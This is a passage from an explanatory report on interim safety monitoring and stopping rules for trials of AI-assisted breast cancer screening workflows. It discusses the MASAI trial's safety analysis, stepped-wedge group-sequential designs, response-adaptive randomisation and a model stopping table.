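Suppose the workflow lowers the share of correct decisions by 2 percentage points in the first quarter of the trial, while people learn it, and raises it by 2 points after that. The average effect to date is −2 points at the first look, after one quarter of the trial, zero at the second look, halfway through, and +1 point at the end. A futility rule based on the trend so far could easily stop the trial halfway, even though the workflow has a lasting benefit.

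Investigators can exclude a training period from the main analysis, or delay futility looks until most people have used the workflow for several months. The harm boundary should apply from the first day, because cancers missed during training also harm patients. Investigators should also set a date by which any early dip in performance must end. Otherwise, a team that believes in its system can explain any bad result as a learning effect.

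Early results can also overstate a workflow's benefit if people check the AI carefully at first and less carefully later. Stopping early for benefit would then lead hospitals to adopt the workflow based on results from its best period.

#### An update can make earlier data irrelevant

Suppose one version of the AI missed 40 cancers and the static baseline missed 20, with 20,000 women in each arm. This gives a *z* of 2.58, which crosses the harm boundary. After an update, the new version and the baseline each missed 40, with another 40,000 women in each arm. The pooled totals of 80 and 60 give a *z* of 1.69, which does not cross the boundary. Pooling hides the old version's harm and makes the new version look worse than it is.

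Analysing each version-locked block separately avoids this. But an update must not cancel a harm alarm, or a developer could escape the harm boundary by releasing a new version whenever results looked bad. After an alarm, a new version should start only if the monitoring committee agrees, and a second reader should at first check its low-review cases.

### MASAI's safety analysis of the first 80,000 women

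In MASAI, Lång and colleagues planned one safety analysis, after 80,000 women had joined. They chose that number because it gave more than 80% power to distinguish a detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women from a rate of 5. They expected a rate of 5 under double reading, but feared that having a single reader for most scans in the AI arm might reduce detection. If the rate in that arm was 3 or lower, they could halt the trial.

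| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | 6.1 (5.4 to 6.9) | 5.1 (4.4 to 5.8) |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| In situ cancers | 60 | 38 |

The ratio of the detection rates was 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5, *p* = 0.052). The whole confidence interval for the AI arm's detection rate was far above the limit of 3, and the trial continued.

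The analysis ruled out a large fall in detection from AI triage. It also gave good evidence against a moderate fall, because the interval for the ratio barely extends below 1. It could not show whether the extra cancers mattered to patients, especially as 22 of the additional 41 were in situ, or whether more cancers would appear between screenings. Lång and colleagues' conclusion that the procedure "can be considered safe" was premature because the interval cancers were not yet known, although the final results supported it.

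The safety limit was also very loose. With a detection rate of 3.5 per 1,000, the AI arm would have stayed above the limit while finding 30% fewer cancers than expected under double reading, about 60 fewer in 40,000 women. A limit relative to the control arm would have detected this shortfall, and would also have adjusted if the women in the trial had more or fewer cancers than the investigators expected.

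The analysis also could not show whether single readers missed cancers in low-scoring scans, because the control arm had no silent scoring. Radiologists found 6 cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. The count may be low because few of these women had cancer or because single readers overlooked some.

The timing of the interim analysis further limited the protection it offered. The analysis came after about three-quarters of the women had joined, and a preliminary result was ready almost eight weeks after the 80,000th woman joined. Until then, the investigators watched whether the trial's overall recall rate fell below its earlier average of 2.1%. This check was not very sensitive to a drop in one arm because it combined both. If the recall rate had dropped to 1.5% in the AI arm and stayed at 2.1% in the control arm, the overall rate would have fallen only to 1.8%.

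### Why stopping a stepped-wedge trial is harder

In a trial that randomises clinic days, each interim look compares two groups of similar size, and if the trial stops, all women get double reading from the next day. A stepped-wedge trial has few treated sites at first and few untreated sites later. The table applies the information formula from *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Grayling, Wason and Mander, 2017) to the earlier example with eight large hospitals and five periods. Information here means the precision of the estimate so far as a share of its final precision.

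| Look after | Hospitals already switched | Information | Approximate O'Brien–Fleming value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 of 8 | 0% | No look possible |
| Period 2 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Period 3 | 4 of 8 | 56% | 2.7 |
| Period 4 | 6 of 8 | 83% | 2.2 |
| Period 5 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 2.0 |

After period 2, the estimate depends on two hospitals in their first months of use, when staff are least experienced. By the end of period 4, the evidence is fairly strong, but six hospitals have switched and stopping would spare only the last two. *Eating, Sleeping, Consoling for Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal (ESC-NOW)* describes a stepped-wedge trial of care for newborns with no planned interim test of the primary outcome, because the early data would be so unbalanced.

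#### Published group-sequential methods

Grayling and colleagues adapted alpha spending to stepped-wedge trials and showed that early stopping is still worthwhile. They based one example on a Syrian trial of communication training for doctors, with four hospitals and five periods. A conventional design needed 1,400 patients. With looks after each period from the second, and stopping allowed for benefit or futility, the expected number fell to about 1,040 if the training had no effect and 1,110 if it worked as planned. But the trial would need 2,080 patients if it never stopped early.

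With only four hospitals, the error rate also rose above its nominal 5%, to as much as 8.1% with one standard estimation method and 6.5% with a better one. Fewer and later looks reduced this problem.

In *Design optimisation and post-trial analysis in group sequential stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, Grayling, Robertson and colleagues (2018) then optimised the stopping boundaries and the order of switching together. Their best designs needed up to 30% fewer measurements on average when the intervention had no effect, without raising the maximum number. They also corrected the final estimate for early stopping. Without this correction, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 92% and 98% of the time.

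Both sets of examples assume a constant effect from the moment a site switches, so they would treat an early dip in performance as lasting. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) uses an early outcome to help estimate how a later one changes with exposure, but its main test used simulated outcomes.

Stopping early also poses practical problems. Hospitals may have joined because the investigators promised them the intervention, and stopping for futility would break that promise. Stopping for benefit implies that the remaining hospitals should switch at once, which may be impossible if the roll-out was gradual because there were too few technicians. Grayling and colleagues still favour futility rules, because 31% of completed stepped-wedge trials in one review found no significant effect on any primary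 outcome.

#### Pausing a step or reversing a site

Investigators can also pause the rollout instead of continuing or stopping the trial. If the results after period 3 are worrying, the next two hospitals keep the static baseline for another three months. In the example, this raises the information from 56% to 71% without exposing another hospital to the adaptive workflow, because four hospitals on each side make a good comparison. The protocol should allow for this, and the hospitals should keep their random order afterwards.

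A pause does not help patients at hospitals that have already switched. If the evidence of harm is convincing, those hospitals must return to the static baseline, which is easy only if they still have their second readers. Hospitals should therefore keep their second readers until the trial ends, even though this delays part of the saving. Analysts should treat a hospital that has switched back as a separate condition. Its radiologists may have lost skill or changed their habits, so the data from before it first switched are a cleaner control.

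### Response-adaptive randomisation

Some trials use **response-adaptive randomisation**, which changes the odds of assignment as results come in so that more patients get the arrangement that is doing better. This requires outcomes that arrive soon enough to affect later assignments. In the case study in *Bayesian adaptive clinical trial designs for respiratory medicine*, the first interim look is after 750 patients have completed 7 days of follow-up, with another after every 250 more. A cancer trial with a two-year outcome would finish recruiting before it had results to guide assignment.

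Unequal groups also require more patients. A trial that assigns 80% of patients to one arm needs 56% more patients than a trial with equal arms to reach the same precision. If equal arms would need 2,000 patients, this trial needs 3,125. Only 625 of them get the arrangement that looks worse, compared with 1,000 under equal arms, but the trial takes longer, and early chance results may have favoured the wrong arm.

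When the favoured arm gets a larger share of the later patients, changes over time can bias the result, as they can in a platform trial that uses older controls. Analysts can remove this bias by comparing the arms within each period.

No such adjustment can correct for how changing the allocation odds affects people. As the odds change, radiologists spend more of their time under one arrangement, the shared queue gets shorter or longer, and habits from one arm carry over to the other in different amounts, so the treatments themselves change during the trial. Equal randomisation with a good harm boundary is better for comparing one adaptive workflow with one static baseline. Response-adaptive randomisation has a stronger case when investigators use a platform to compare many thresholds, learn within hours whether each decision was right, and want to drop the worst thresholds quickly.

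### A model stopping table

An independent data monitoring committee normally reviews the interim results. The University of Washington slides describe a group of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who meet once or twice a year. They recommend whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor makes the decision, almost always following their recommendation. A trial of adaptive allocation also needs a committee member who understands how people work with AI, and no member should have ties to the AI's developer. Lång and colleagues describe an internal analysis of MASAI's safety data and do not mention such a committee.

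The committee should not share interim results with the radiologists. If the radiologists heard that the adaptive arm was missing cancers, they would probably request more second readings, which would change the workflow under test. But the committee meets only twice a year and cannot respond to a software fault in time, so hospital staff need the authority to restore full review immediately.

The table is for a trial that tests the invented service's workflow by randomising clinic days at several hospitals. The boundaries are illustrative. Investigators should simulate them together because each additional harm rule makes a false stop more likely.

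| Metric | Boundary | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans that did not get the review the rule specified | Any scan left unread, or more than 1% wrongly routed in a day | Return to two readers the same day and reread the affected scans | The hospital's lead radiologist |
| Share of scans sent to one reader | Outside 55% to 65% for two weeks | Check the threshold, scanners and patient mix | The trial's technical lead, who informs the committee |
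| Errors in a monthly random audit of 600 low-review scans | Three or more | Audit 3,000 more; restore the second reader if the error rate is above 0.3% | An independent safety officer, between committee meetings |
| Cancers found at screening, overall and among low-review cases | *z* of 1.96 or more towards harm at any of four looks | Pause the adaptive arm and review the missed cases | The committee recommends and the sponsor decides |
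| Cancers missed within two years | *z* of 1.96 or more towards harm at any look | End the adaptive arm, and invite women back if the review finds missed cancers | The committee recommends and the sponsor decides |
| Cancers missed within two years | *z* beyond 4.05, 2.86 or 2.34 towards benefit at the first three looks | Consider stopping for benefit, after checking that the effect lasts | The committee recommends and the sponsor decides |
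| Reduction in radiologists' hours | Below 10% after a six-month training period | Consider stopping for futility | The steering committee, on the monitoring committee's advice |
| AI version, threshold or display | Any change | Start a new block and analyse it separately; keep earlier harm warnings in force | The steering committee, with the monitoring committee's agreement after a harm alarm |
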